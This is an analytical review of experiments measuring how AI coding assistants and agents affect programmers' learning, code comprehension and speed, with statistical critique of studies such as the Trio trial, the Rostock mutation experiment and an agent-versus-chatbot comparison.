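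Some of these errors force a programmer to learn how Trio works. The program below should wait two seconds and print "hello", but it contains two mistakes that participants made.

```python
import trio

async def greet():
    trio.sleep(2)
    print("hello")

async def main():
    async with trio.open_nursery() as nursery:
        nursery.start_soon(greet())

trio.run(main)
```

In Trio, a nursery starts tasks and waits for them to finish. It needs the function `greet` itself, but the brackets in `greet()` call the function too early, so Python stops with a TypeError. Once the programmer removes those brackets, the program prints "hello" immediately, and Python warns that `sleep` was never awaited. Calling an asynchronous function only prepares the work, and `await` is needed to run it. Fixing both mistakes teaches the programmer something the quiz tested, whereas someone who pastes a correct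 version may never notice the `await`.

Code-reading questions come closest to testing program comprehension, so the trial provides more evidence about learning to diagnose faults in Trio than about working out what a given piece of code does.

The blogger jenniferplusplus, in *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, rejects the explanation based on errors and time, pointing out that the AI users who spent longest on the task had the lowest scores. This is a good argument against time as the explanation but a weaker one against errors, because Shen and Tamkin argue that people learn by fixing errors themselves, and these AI users had the assistant fix theirs.

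The same review argues that the comparison is unfair because the control group worked under time pressure in a bare online editor, apparently without code completion. The last pilot partly supports this. Only 60% of the control group finished, compared with 90% of the AI group, and control participants were getting stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints before the main trial, and the gap in quiz scores fell from d = 1.7 to 0.738, though a pilot of 20 people can easily exaggerate an effect. Four of the 26 control participants still ran out of time in the main trial. They had less chance to learn from the second task, which should have lowered the control group's score, but the group still scored higher than the AI group. The trial can't show how large the gap would be in a normal editor, but poor tools don't explain why the control group learned more.

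### Why the AI group was not clearly faster

The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the control group in about 25, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.391). The small gap is surprising because the assistant could write both solutions on request. But some AI users spent up to 11 minutes composing questions, and nine of the 26 retyped the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it. Those who retyped took about as long as the control group and did no better on the quiz than those who pasted.

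The software engineer Goedecke calculates in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that AI users who didn't retype code were 25% faster. That comparison excludes people after the fact, so it doesn't measure the average effect of having the assistant, but it does suggest that the small average gain reflects how these people worked. The 35-minute limit also hides part of the difference, because the four control participants who didn't finish would have needed more time. The study's result therefore doesn't show that AI saves no time on an unfamiliar library.

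### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
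| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Progressive reliance | Began with questions, then delegated | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Iterative debugging | Repeatedly asked the AI to check or fix code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

It is tempting to conclude that developers can let AI write their code as long as they ask about it afterwards. But only two people did this. The published gap and effect size imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, which gives a rough margin of error for a group's average:

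margin = 1.96 × 21 ÷ √(number of people)

The margin of error is 29 points either way for two people, 21 for four, and 16 for seven. The difference between 86% and 68% could easily be due to chance.

Luck is less likely to explain the gap between the top three patterns (12 people, averaging 69%) and the bottom three (12 people, averaging 33%). But people chose how to use the assistant; only access to it was randomly assigned. Someone who already understood asynchronous programming could ask precise questions about concepts and would also do well on the quiz, while someone who was lost may have kept asking the AI to fix things. In either case, their understanding would have shaped how they used the AI, not the other way round. Shen and Tamkin also labelled patterns "high-scoring" or "low-scoring" based on the quiz results, so it would be unfair to compare the top 12 people with the whole control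 group, which included both weak and strong members.

Anthropic says that this analysis doesn't establish cause, and Fan and *When the Scaffold Stays On* also distinguish the randomised average from the patterns. Researchers have to assign a pattern to find out whether it helps. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues that came close to this, with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor later scored 17% lower on an exam than those who practised without AI, while those whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions showed no detectable loss.

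*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) randomly assigned 78 novices to build a web application by hand, with unrestricted AI, or with AI code that they had to explain before using. Working without AI afterwards, 69% of the hand-coding group, 23% of the unrestricted group and 62% of the explanation group repaired a fault planted in their application. This is better evidence that explaining code helps, but it measures how well participants understood their own application, not how much they learned. Moreover, the required explanation had to cover how the code updated the application's state, which is where the fault was.

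### Novices writing C

Bergh and Vassar recruited 59 computer science students at the University of New South Wales and analysed the results of 55. The students had 30 minutes to complete three C functions. Twenty-nine could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4.5, and 26 could use Google with its AI features switched off. They then answered ten open questions without seeing their code, and the same questions again 48 hours later. Three markers graded each answer without knowing which group the student was in.

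| Measure | ChatGPT | Google without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Time spent | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |
| Recall quiz, immediately | 41% | 53% |
| Recall quiz, 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |
| Accurately recalled a line of their code, immediately | 48% | 85% |
| Accurately recalled a line of their code, 48 hours later | 45% | 65% |
| Share of the code they considered their own | 45% | 81% |

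The ChatGPT group did better on the task and worse on the quiz, and both differences were statistically significant. The quiz gap was about the same after two days, so the ChatGPT users had learned less during the session rather than forgotten faster. The control group also spent about 50% more time on the problems, and Bergh and Vassar acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of extra time and deeper thought.

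The students' ratings of effort suggest that both may have mattered. On a nine-point scale, the two groups reported the same effort on the first task. By the third, reported effort had risen by about 2.3 points without AI and 1.1 with it, although both groups reported that the tasks had become harder. The researchers also tracked pupil size and heart rate but lost too much data to draw conclusions.

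The low sense of ownership is less clearly a harm. Fifteen of the 29 ChatGPT users pasted in the problem and accepted the answer, so they were right to say much of the code wasn't theirs. The other 14 wrote their own code and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. Bergh and Vassar didn't assign these approaches or report separate quiz scores for them, so the 41% is an average across two very different ways of working.

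One student asked ChatGPT for hints instead of answers, which is roughly what advice based on the Trio patterns would recommend. The conversation went in circles, and the student ran out of time on the second task. The researchers excluded this student and two from the control group because they never attempted the third task, and excluded a fourth for not using ChatGPT. Dropping people who struggled may have raised the averages slightly, but four exclusions are unlikely to explain a 12-point gap.

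Earlier evidence on beginners was more favourable to AI. Kazemitabaar, Ericson and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, taught programming to 69 children aged 10 to 17. Those with Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, scored 1.8 times as high when writing code and did no worse when they later changed code by hand. According to Bergh and Vassar's summary, their retention also did not differ significantly from that of the children without Codex, immediately or a week later. The children were younger and the AI was weaker, and it's unclear which difference matters.

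### Learning less per task but doing more tasks

Goedecke accepts that developers learn less from a task when AI does it, but argues that they may still learn more overall if they complete more tasks. Someone who learns 75% as much per task learns the same amount overall by doing a third more tasks in the same time.

Compared with the control group, the AI group's score per hour of work was lower in the Trio trial but higher in the C experiment. In the Trio trial, the AI group scored 75% as high and worked about 1.09 times as fast, so its score per hour was about 18% lower (0.75 × 1.09 ≈ 0.82). In the C experiment, the ChatGPT group scored 77% as high on the immediate quiz but worked 1.47 times as fast, so its score per hour was about 13% higher (0.77 × 1.47 ≈ 1.13).

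This gain assumes that the students learned everything reflected in their quiz scores during the session. If they could have answered more than about 15% of the quiz beforehand, which is plausible since some questions covered general programming, the ChatGPT group also learned less per hour. The calculation also assumes that each extra task teaches as much as the one before, and that developers spend the time they save on tasks that are new to them.

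## Testing developers on code they have just produced, with and without AI

The Trio quiz covered the library in general. Two experiments published in 2026 instead tested people on their own programs soon after they finished them. Participants in both could look at their code during the test, so they didn't have to rely on memory alone.

### One method by hand, one by chat and one unseen

Oertel and colleagues ran the Rostock experiment with 35 students, academic staff and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. Each person was given three small problems: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices for different types of customer. Each problem needed one method, Java's name for a function. Participants read the description before they learned whether they would write the method by hand, use a chat assistant or skip the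 programming. Expecting help therefore could not make them read less carefully, at least until the third problem, when they could work out which condition was left.

The assistant ran on Qwen3-32B, an openly available model that the researchers hosted themselves to protect participants' data. They turned off its step-by-step reasoning so it would answer faster. In ten trial runs, it never solved the grade problem on the first attempt from the description alone, so participants who used the assistant on that problem probably had to prompt again or fix the code. The researchers ran their own tests on every solution and sent people back to fix any that failed, so all the methods in the comprehension test basically worked.

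After participants finished programming, the experimenter inserted mutations into the code by hand. Participants then searched for them using only the description, a sample call and the code.

| Measure | Written by hand | Made with the assistant | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Correct code marked as faulty | 3 of 127 marks | 4 of 116 marks | 17 of 134 marks |
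| Search time, raw average | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per mutation, raw average | 37.1 | 60.4 | 108.5 |
| Seconds per mutation, modelled | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Found mutations credited to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | No figure |

Participants found 124 of 140 mutations in the code they had written and 112 of 140 in the code they had made with the assistant. They missed about one more mutation for every three people in the code made with the assistant.

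### Raw and modelled times

The raw seconds per mutation are ordinary averages, so a few very slow searches raise them a lot. One participant took more than 300 seconds per mutation in generated code, and two did in unseen code. If nine people took 40 seconds and a tenth took 300, the ordinary average would be 66 seconds, but averaging the logarithms of the times and converting back would give 49.

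Oertel and colleagues' model works with logarithms in this way. It also adjusts for the problem, the order, and the participants' experience and skill, and it allows for some people being faster than others in every condition. As in METR's regression, e to the power b gives the ratio of two times. Between generated and self-written code, b was −0.245:

e^(−0.245) ≈ 0.78

Participants therefore needed about 22% less time per mutation in code they had written themselves. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 38% less (p = 0.043), so the experiment supports a difference but gives only an imprecise estimate of its size.

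Generated code took 63% longer per mutation than self-written code in the raw averages and 28% longer in the model. Dividing the raw 60.4 by the modelled 32.5 would give 86% longer, which is meaningless because it mixes raw and modelled figures.

The researchers also mistakenly write that participants took "268% longer" in self-written code than in unseen code, which reverses the comparison and misreads the ratio. Participants took about 2.7 times as long in unseen code (87.2 divided by 32.5), or 168% longer.

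Scoring by time per mutation can reward people who stop early. Someone who spots one obvious mutation in 20 seconds and submits scores better than someone who finds all four in two minutes, an average of 30 seconds each. The share of mutations found doesn't have this problem, and it puts the three conditions in the same order.

### Memory or understanding

Participants said afterwards which mutations they had found because they remembered the original code. If the shares in the table hold for the whole group, they found about 74 mutations from memory in self-written code and 38 in generated code. They found the rest, about 50 in self-written code and 74 in generated code, mostly by working out what the code did.

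Memory could therefore fully explain why people found more faults in code they wrote themselves. They don't have to reason about a fault they already recognise, so the 50 doesn't show that they reasoned worse about their own code. The experiment is better evidence that people remember code they wrote than that they fail to follow the logic of code they generated. Oertel and colleagues reply that memory and comprehension both contribute to cognitive debt. That is reasonable for a developer who returns to the code the same afternoon, but less so for one who returns the next year.

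The comparison with unseen code has a similar complication. Participants needed about half as long per mutation in generated code as in unseen code, which suggests that prompting an assistant and judging its answers teaches people something. But they had also spent several minutes working on the problem, while for the unseen code they had only read a description. Some of what they knew was probably about the problem (invoices or grades, for example) rather than the code.

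The unseen code was also mostly AI-generated. The researchers took one solution from an existing Java library and had a language model write the other two. One participant said human-written code was usually easier to understand, but the example they gave was unseen code that a model had written.

### Ratings, checking and heavy reliance

Before anyone mentioned a comprehension test, 33 participants rated how well they understood their two solutions. Twenty-four gave the top score to the code they had written themselves, and 17 gave it to the code made with the assistant. Twelve rated their own code higher, and three the generated code.

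After searching for mutations, all the participants agreed that they generally understand generated code less well. But the researchers had told them by then what the study was about, so the earlier ratings are better evidence. In interviews, five participants said they thought their own mistakes while programming had helped them, because they then knew where to look for mutations.

The assistant saved people time, but they didn't spend it on extra checking. In the screen recordings, 27 participants ran the test suite on generated code and 25 on self-written code, and the numbers who ran the program were also almost the same. Ten admitted checking the generated code only superficially, and one described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done".

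Oertel and colleagues also measured how heavily each person had relied on the assistant, using the share of lines in the final code that had appeared in its replies and how much of the problem description the person had copied into prompts. Higher values on either measure were associated with slower searches, and the two together with a larger slowdown than their separate effects would predict. People who rated their skill with language models one point higher on a five-point scale took about 35% longer per mutation.

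The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and it rests on one solution from each of 35 people. As in the Trio trial, participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who found the problem hard may have both copied more and searched more slowly. Still, people have the least reason to think about the code when they paste in a description and keep the answer.

### Ten minutes saved and thirty seconds lost

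Programming took 14 minutes 31 seconds on average with the assistant and 24 minutes 41 seconds without it. The later search took 30 seconds longer in generated code. All of these are raw averages:

saved while programming: 24 min 41 s − 14 min 31 s = 10 min 10 s

lost while searching: 2 min 33 s − 2 min 3 s = 30 s

On these figures, a developer could return to the method 20 times, losing half a minute each time, before losing more time than the assistant saved. The modelled saving is larger, with programming by hand taking 91% longer rather than the 70% in the raw data, but there is no modelled figure for total search time to compare it with.

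The mutations that people missed matter more than the 30 seconds. With the assistant, each person missed about 0.34 more mutations. After the slower search, 580 seconds of the saving remain, so the assistant stops paying for itself when a missed fault costs

580 s ÷ 0.34 ≈ 1,700 s, or about 28 minutes

A fault that reaches customers can easily take longer than that to trace and repair. But real methods don't contain four planted faults, so developers would miss far fewer per method than this calculation assumes. For small, working, easily tested code, the assistant probably still saves time.

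### Why the calculation doesn't scale up

The results for one method can't simply be multiplied to estimate the effect on a large system. For 100 methods, multiplying would give about 17 hours of programming saved and 50 minutes of searching added, but a developer would also have to know how the methods affect one another, and 100 methods form 4,950 pairs. In the Rostock experiment, participants had the whole method in front of them, and even the invoice problem involved only a few classes, Java's units for grouping related code. Developers can understand a small method mostly by reading it carefully, but to understand a large system they also need to know which parts to read, which the experiment didn't test.

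The test also came soon after the programming. In 2018, before developers had today's AI assistants, Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues, in *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, asked 60 open-source developers how well they still knew a file they had worked on. They fitted the answers to a forgetting curve that the psychologist Ebbinghaus had proposed:

share still familiar = e^(−days ÷ s)

A larger s means slower forgetting. The median s was 65 days for the 27 developers who had edited their file only once. A developer with that s would lose under 2% of their familiarity after one day and about half after 45 days (65 × ln 2). The developers rated their own familiarity, and those who returned to a file repeatedly stayed more familiar with it. Even so, the Rostock participants searched their code when having written it by hand would help their memory most.

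Nobody has repeated the search after 45 days. By then, the advantage of self-written code may have faded along with the memory, or the people who designed the code may relearn it faster because they once knew the reasons for it. Bergh and Vassar have some evidence from a delay of two days. The difference between their groups in accurately recalling a line of code narrowed, because more of the students without AI forgot the exact line. But the number who couldn't recall any line stayed at one of 26 without AI and rose from seven to 12 of 29 with ChatGPT. The students without AI seem to have forgotten the exact wording but kept the gist.

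Krüger and colleagues also found that developers knew a file better if they had written more of its current lines (a correlation of 0.55). In 2018, the developers' teammates wrote the other lines. If the same holds when an AI writes them, a team that generates most of its code would start out less familiar with it and then forget it at the usual rate. Reading other people's changes may not make up for this, since developers who said they tracked changes to their files knew those files no better than developers who didn't.

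The participants also knew that the code contained faults and had an accurate description of what it should do, while a developer maintaining an old codebase often has neither advantage. The experiment tested only a chat assistant with a fairly weak model. A stronger model would probably have solved each problem at once, saving more time and giving people less reason to study the code.

### Explaining one's own code before AI

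Computing teachers were asking students to explain their own programs before AI assistants were common, with mixed results. In *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021) questioned students in an online JavaScript course in autumn 2020 about code they had written. About a third of the students got at least one question wrong after an exercise on functions, and about a third did after one on loops. About half did after a harder exercise on programs that respond to mouse clicks.

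One question was where the values came from when students tried out their function on the test page provided. Of the 71 students whose function had passed every automated test, 19 gave a wrong or irrelevant answer. Beginners, at least, don't always fully understand even working code they wrote by hand, so any loss of understanding from AI has to be measured against a group that worked without it.

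### Sixty-nine people questioned about their own programs

In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues tested 47 students, eight researchers and 14 professional developers in Italy, Spain and Switzerland on code they had just produced with and without AI. Each person did two programming tasks of up to 75 minutes, one with any AI tools they liked and one with none. One task was to build a program from scratch, such as a gift list that saves itself to a file, and the other was to extend existing code, for example by adding scores and a nickname prompt to the game Snake. The order of the tasks and which one allowed AI were randomized.

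After each task, OpenAI's o1 model wrote questions about the participant's code. Usually six were closed questions about which line did a certain job, and three were open questions about the program's logic and the reasons for the participant's choices. Participants had 20 minutes to answer and could look at their code but not use the web or AI. The researchers threw out 120 of the 1,170 questions as trivial or meaningless and graded the answers without knowing who had used AI.

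Each person answered questions about their own program, so no two people took the same test. To check that o1 hadn't written harder questions for the AI users, two of the researchers rated the difficulty of 100 questions without knowing where they came from. They found almost no difference.

Martin-Lopez and colleagues use "code ownership" to mean the ability to answer questions about code one has just written, whereas Bergh and Vassar use "ownership" to mean how much of the code students felt was theirs.

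| Median result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the program (of 100) | 84 | 35 |
| Correct answers | 87.5% | 100% |
| Minutes spent programming | 43 | 63 |
| Minutes spent answering | 14 | 11 |

The gain in completeness is large and holds up in every check the researchers ran. Neither of the two differences in time was statistically significant when the analysis was limited to each person's first task, which excluded any carryover from earlier tasks. The time data also covered only 53 people, because sixteen students had switched off the logger by mistake.

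### From an odds ratio to a probability

The drop from 100% to 87.5% is smaller than it looks, because people answered only four to nine questions per task. A score of 87.5% means seven right out of eight, so the typical participant with AI got one more question wrong. On average, using AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about one to 11. Many people without AI got everything right, so the questions couldn't measure any further advantage they may have had.

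The researchers' main estimate is an odds ratio of 0.58. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

The odds ratio of 0.58 means that the odds of a correct answer are 42% lower with AI, but the chance falls by less. Someone with a 90% chance of answering correctly without AI has odds of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. With AI, the odds become 9 × 0.58 ≈ 5.2, or a chance of 5.2 ÷ 6.2 ≈ 84%. For a harder question that people get right half the time without AI, the same ratio lowers the chance to about 37%.

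| Answers included | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | A 90% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.58 | 0.38 to 0.91 | 84% |
| First task only | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.99 | 78% |
| Open questions | 0.45 | 0.23 to 0.88 | 80% |
| Closed questions | 0.61 | 0.34 to 1.08 | 85% |
| Researchers and professionals only | 0.55 | 0.17 to 1.79 | 83% |

The loss is statistically significant for the open questions but not for the closed ones. This doesn't mean that AI users lost only the ability to explain their code, because the closed questions also show a loss (p = 0.09) and the two intervals overlap almost entirely. The open questions also weren't all about reasons, since one required a description of every block in a function.

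A larger loss on questions about reasons would still make sense. A participant can find the line that sorts a list by reading the code, even if the AI wrote it. But if the AI chose the sorting method, the participant may never have had a reason for the choice, like the developer whose AI added an unrequested maximum to the library's late fee.

### Who lost the most

Bachelor's students scored almost the same with AI as without it, with medians of 87% and 88% correct. Some of their tasks dictated most of the design, which left little to ask about. The gap was largest among master's students, whose median was 67% with AI and 100% without.

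Twelve of the 13 master's students did the same two tasks, and the gap was widest on writing a set of tests from scratch. Students who used AI for that task averaged 90 out of 100 for completeness and 55% on the questions, while those who worked without it averaged 46 for completeness and 93% on the questions. Martin-Lopez and colleagues conclude that the more the AI helps, the more understanding people lose.

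That conclusion needs more evidence, because different students did this task with and without AI, and the published averages suggest that one group was stronger. Over both tasks, master's students averaged 62% on the questions with AI and 75% without. If about half of them used AI on each task, then on the other task, adapting and repairing existing tests, the AI users would have averaged about 69% and the others about 57%. The students who wrote tests without AI would then have scored higher on both tasks, including the one they did with AI. This rough calculation ignores the thirteenth student, but it shows how easily a few strong students' scores can be mistaken for an effect of the tool.

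For the 22 researchers and professionals, the odds ratio was about the same as for everyone else, but the interval runs from a large loss to a sizeable gain. The experiment therefore shows a loss for a group made up mostly of students, but doesn't establish whether experienced developers share it. The experimenters also kept no detailed record of how participants used the AI, so they can't compare those who pasted in whole solutions with those who asked a few questions.

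### Explaining less of a larger program

People with AI also had more to explain, since their programs did more. Multiplying the median completeness by the median share of correct answers gives a rough estimate of how much working code developers could explain. Without AI, that is 35 × 100% = 35 points of completeness. With AI, it is 84 × 87.5% = 73.5 points, leaving 10.5 points that developers couldn't explain. Multiplying medians isn't exact, and the questions sampled only parts of each program, but AI users plausibly ended up with both more working code that they could explain and more that they couldn't.

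The AI users had more code that they couldn't explain, so they were worse off by Osmani's definition of comprehension debt. Whether they were worse off by Tavantzis and colleagues' definition depends on whether they later have to change that code.

AI users also consulted their code more while answering, switching between the questions and their files an average of 87 times per task, against 34 for developers without AI. Their programs were longer, which explains some of the difference, but they also switched more often per line of code (0.55 times against 0.37). They seem to have put off at least some of their reading until they were asked how the program worked.

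## Coding agents compared with chatbots: who understands the result

The experiments by Oertel and colleagues and by Martin-Lopez and colleagues compared AI help with none, but many developers now choose between a chatbot and an agent. *(Im)Paired Programming*, published in July 2026, compared these two by having 54 computer science students build a small web game with one or the other, then testing how well they understood their own code. The agent users built better games in less time but scored lower on the test. When they later had to extend their games without the agent, they did about as well as the chatbot users.

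### One game, two assistants

The researchers recruited 59 students from two American universities, who took part for extra credit, and dropped five who failed attention checks. The students averaged 5.4 years of programming and 16 months of programming with AI. Everyone began with a 12-question quiz on HTML, CSS and JavaScript, the languages that control a web page's structure, appearance and behaviour. The two groups scored about the same.

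The students then had 50 minutes to build "zic-zac-zoe", a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a row or column. The page also had to be centred and show whose turn it was.

Each student got one of two assistants at random, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The agent, an open-source tool called Aider, edited the student's files, showed the changes as a diff to accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The chatbot couldn't see the files. It refused to debug code or write the game, and offered only generic snippets of five lines or fewer, so students had to write the code themselves or adapt the snippets.

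The researchers gave the second group this limited chatbot because people told to work without AI often use ChatGPT anyway. Shen and Tamkin had the same problem in their pilots.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro graded each game against 15 rules, and its grades on 20 games matched one researcher's almost perfectly. Agent users finished sooner, and their games met more of the rules. They sent 5.8 prompts on average, compared with 11.6 for chatbot users, and their JavaScript files were longer (125 lines versus 83), probably in part because their games did more.

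### Questions written from each student's code

As soon as the students submitted their games, they got 12 questions about their own code, three each of four kinds. The researchers hadn't told them to expect a test. The students couldn't look at their files, although some questions showed a snippet.

- **Names.** Students picked out the functions, page elements and style selectors in their code from a list that also contained invented ones. A student whose code had a function called `playTurn` might see `endTurn` as a decoy.
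- **Own snippet.** Students saw two snippets that did the same thing and chose the one from their own code.
- **Purpose.** Students saw one of their snippets and chose the best of four descriptions of what it was for or how it worked.
- **Effect of a change.** Students chose what would happen if someone altered part of a snippet. Suppose the JavaScript finds the line showing whose turn it is by its label, `status`. If someone renames the label to `game-status` and changes nothing else, that line never updates.

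OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the decoys and filled in question templates with details from each student's code. In the samples the researchers checked, 94% to 100% of the recall questions (the first two kinds) were accurate, with similar rates for both groups. In 40 questions of the other two kinds, every answer marked as correct was correct. The style of AI-written decoys can reveal that they are wrong, so two students tried 12 recall questions about code they had never seen. They got 38% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

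These checks are fairly thorough, but they don't cover one possible source of bias. The researchers skipped purpose and change questions about features a student hadn't attempted. Chatbot users had more unfinished games, so they were probably asked fewer questions about the parts they found hardest, which would raise their average.

### Recognising code and predicting what it does

| Question type | Agent users | Chatbot users | Difference in percentage points | p |
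|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 70.1% | 79.3% | −9.3 | 0.035 |
| Own snippet | 59.3% | 96.0% | −36.7 | Below 0.001 |
| Purpose | 63.0% | 86.0% | −23.0 | 0.004 |
| Effect of a change | 74.1% | 75.0% | −0.9 | 0.92 |

The gap of 36.7 points on the snippet questions means that the average agent user got about one more question wrong out of three. It is larger than it looks, because a student who guesses between two snippets is right half the time. If students either recognise their snippet or guess at random, then

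share recognised = 2 × score − 1

This gives 92% for the chatbot users and only 19% for the agent users.

However, a student could understand both snippets perfectly and still not recognise which one was in the file, because they did the same job. The largest gap in the experiment is therefore mostly evidence about memory rather than understanding, like the advantage that participants in the Rostock experiment had with code they had typed themselves.

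The purpose questions are better evidence, because students could see the snippet and still scored 23 points lower if an agent had written it. But one of the three question templates was about how a CSS selector determines which parts of a page it affects, which is general knowledge about CSS. The chatbot users had just spent up to 50 minutes writing web code, and 43% of their prompts asked for help with syntax. Some of their advantage may come from web programming they had just learned rather than from a better understanding of their own game.

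Agent users did about as well as chatbot users on questions about the effect of a change, which test the ability that someone maintaining a program needs most. The researchers suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that working with an agent teaches people how the website behaves but not what its code contains. The first explanation is unconvincing, since both groups got about a quarter of the answers wrong. The experiment is too small to show that the groups did equally well. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 18 points worse for agent users to 16 points better.

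The same six researchers had found a similar pattern while testing the website they adapted for this experiment. *VibeJam* (Balepur, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the site, where people build web pages with an AI agent while the researchers log what they do. Five students with experience of AI coding used it to recreate tic-tac-toe, Snake and Connect Four, working until they were satisfied with the result. GPT-5.2 then wrote 27 questions about their websites. The students scored 76%, where guessing would give 50%. They scored 87.5% on questions about which features the site had and 62.5% on questions about which JavaScript functions its code contained.

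Students can answer the feature questions if they have played the game, so the gap between these two scores is unsurprising. There is also no comparison group for the 76%. In the later experiment, even the chatbot users, who wrote most of their code themselves, scored only 79% on the names in it, so some of what the five students missed was probably ordinary forgetting. With so few people, the case study by Balepur and colleagues shows mainly that a language model can write accurate questions about a person's own code.

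### Extending the game without the agent

After the questions, students had 20 minutes to add three features to their games: a win for taking all four corners, red and blue symbols for the two players, and a reset button. Only 16% said afterwards that they had expected to be asked. Everyone used the limited chatbot, so nobody could hand the work to an agent. Gemini graded the results against 12 new rules.

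Agent users scored about four percentage points higher, a difference of less than half a rule. The confidence interval runs from 16 points lower to 24 points higher (p = 0.71), so the experiment shows no clear difference.

The design probably helped the agent users because chatbot users were more likely to start with a game that didn't let players take turns or couldn't detect a win. A game with the first fault automatically failed all three rules about colours, and one with the second failed both rules about corners, however well the student understood the code. But the design probably also hurt the agent users, who had a five-minute warm-up, while the chatbot users had spent the whole first task learning to work with the chatbot. The agent users also sent more prompts during the extension (6.8 against 4.7), perhaps because they were still learning what the agent would do.

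The researchers conclude that agents don't prepare people to extend their code. They argue that agent users started with better games but understood them less well, and that these two effects cancelled out. To separate the effects, they fitted a path model, which divides the difference between the groups into the parts associated with each intermediate result.

| Route from using the agent to the extension score | Percentage points |
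|---|---|
| Through a better first game | +17.7 |
| Through lower comprehension | −20.4 |
| Any other route | +6.5 |
| Total | +3.8 |

Without the first row, the total is about −14 points. The researchers emphasise this reversal, in which agent users did worse on the extension than chatbot users whose first games were just as good.

### The problem with controlling for the first game

Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but comparing only students whose first games were equally good undoes this, because the tool affected how good the games were. Almost anyone could make a good game with the agent, while a student usually needed some skill to make one with the chatbot.

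The researchers' own regressions show this. They predicted each outcome from the assistant and the score on the opening quiz:

outcome = a + b × chatbot + c × quiz + d × (chatbot × quiz) + error

Here "chatbot" is 1 for chatbot users and 0 for agent users, so c is the effect of a higher quiz score among agent users, and c + d is the effect among chatbot users. For the quality of the first game, c + d was clearly positive and c was not, so students with higher quiz scores built better first games with the chatbot, but quiz scores made no clear difference with the agent.

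This can create a false reversal. Suppose, for example, that half of each group are strong programmers and half are weak, and that the agent never harms anyone's ability to extend a game.

| | Agent: first game works? | Agent: extension score | Chatbot: first game works? | Chatbot: extension score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong students | Yes | 80% | Yes | 80% |
| Weak students | Yes | 50% | No | 30% |
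| Average of everyone | | 65% | | 55% |
| Average of those with a working game | | 65% | | 80% |

The agent makes no difference to strong students and helps weak ones, so agent users are ten points ahead overall. Among students whose first game worked, agent users are 15 points behind, because the chatbot users there are all strong while the agent users include weak students. Researchers who controlled for whether the first game worked would wrongly conclude that the agent had damaged students' ability to extend their code.

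The analysis also adjusted for the quiz score, which removes some of this distortion. But 12 multiple-choice questions can't measure everything that helps someone finish a game with a chatbot, such as persistence or skill at planning the logic. The estimated effect of −20.4 points through lower comprehension has the same weakness. Use of the agent was randomly assigned, but comprehension wasn't, and a student who is better in some way the quiz missed would probably do well on both the comprehension questions and the extension. The researchers may be right that lower comprehension hurt the agent users, but the regressions can't establish it.

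The difference of +3.8 points doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. It is also more useful in practice, because a student who chooses an agent gets the better first game and the weaker understanding together. Researchers who want everyone to start the extension with working code could do what Oertel and colleagues did and have participants fix their solutions until they pass the tests. The chatbot users would then spend longer with their code, but that is part of working without an agent.

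None of this weakens the comprehension result, which comes from comparing the full randomly assigned groups. The researchers worried that unfinished games might have led to easier questions, so they repeated the comparison, controlling for the quality of the first game. Agent users still scored lower, and game quality was barely related to comprehension.

The regressions show that when students used the agent, novices submitted games as good as those of more skilled students but understood their own games less well. A teacher or employer who looks only at the finished program therefore can't tell the two groups apart.

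### Pasted prompts, accepted edits and shorter code

The researchers also looked for habits associated with better understanding among the 27 agent users. They sorted 152 prompts by strategy and recorded how students handled the agent's edits.

| What agent users did at least once | Students | Average comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the agent to explain the code | 6 | 63.5% |
| Pasted in the task requirements | 25 | 65.4% |
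| Asked the agent to fix a mistake | 5 | 69.2% |
| Named specific code in the prompt | 9 | 74.3% |
| Sent a new prompt without reviewing the edits, which accepted them automatically | 6 | 61.5% |
| Accepted all edits with one click | 20 | 66.4% |
| Accepted edits file by file | 7 | 77.7% |

The table suggests that careful users understand more, but the comparisons are weak. The same student can appear in several rows. Since 25 of the 27 students pasted in requirements at least once, their 65.4% is close to the average for the whole group, and most of the nine who named specific code must also be among the 25. The students who accepted edits file by file had scored higher on the opening quiz than those who accepted them automatically (71% against 60%), so they may have understood more because they already knew more. The researchers call these analyses exploratory.

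The six people who asked for explanations scored lower than the groups that used other prompting strategies. In the Trio trial, the two people who had the AI write code and then asked questions about it scored highest. Both groups are very small, and the six may have asked for explanations because they were confused.

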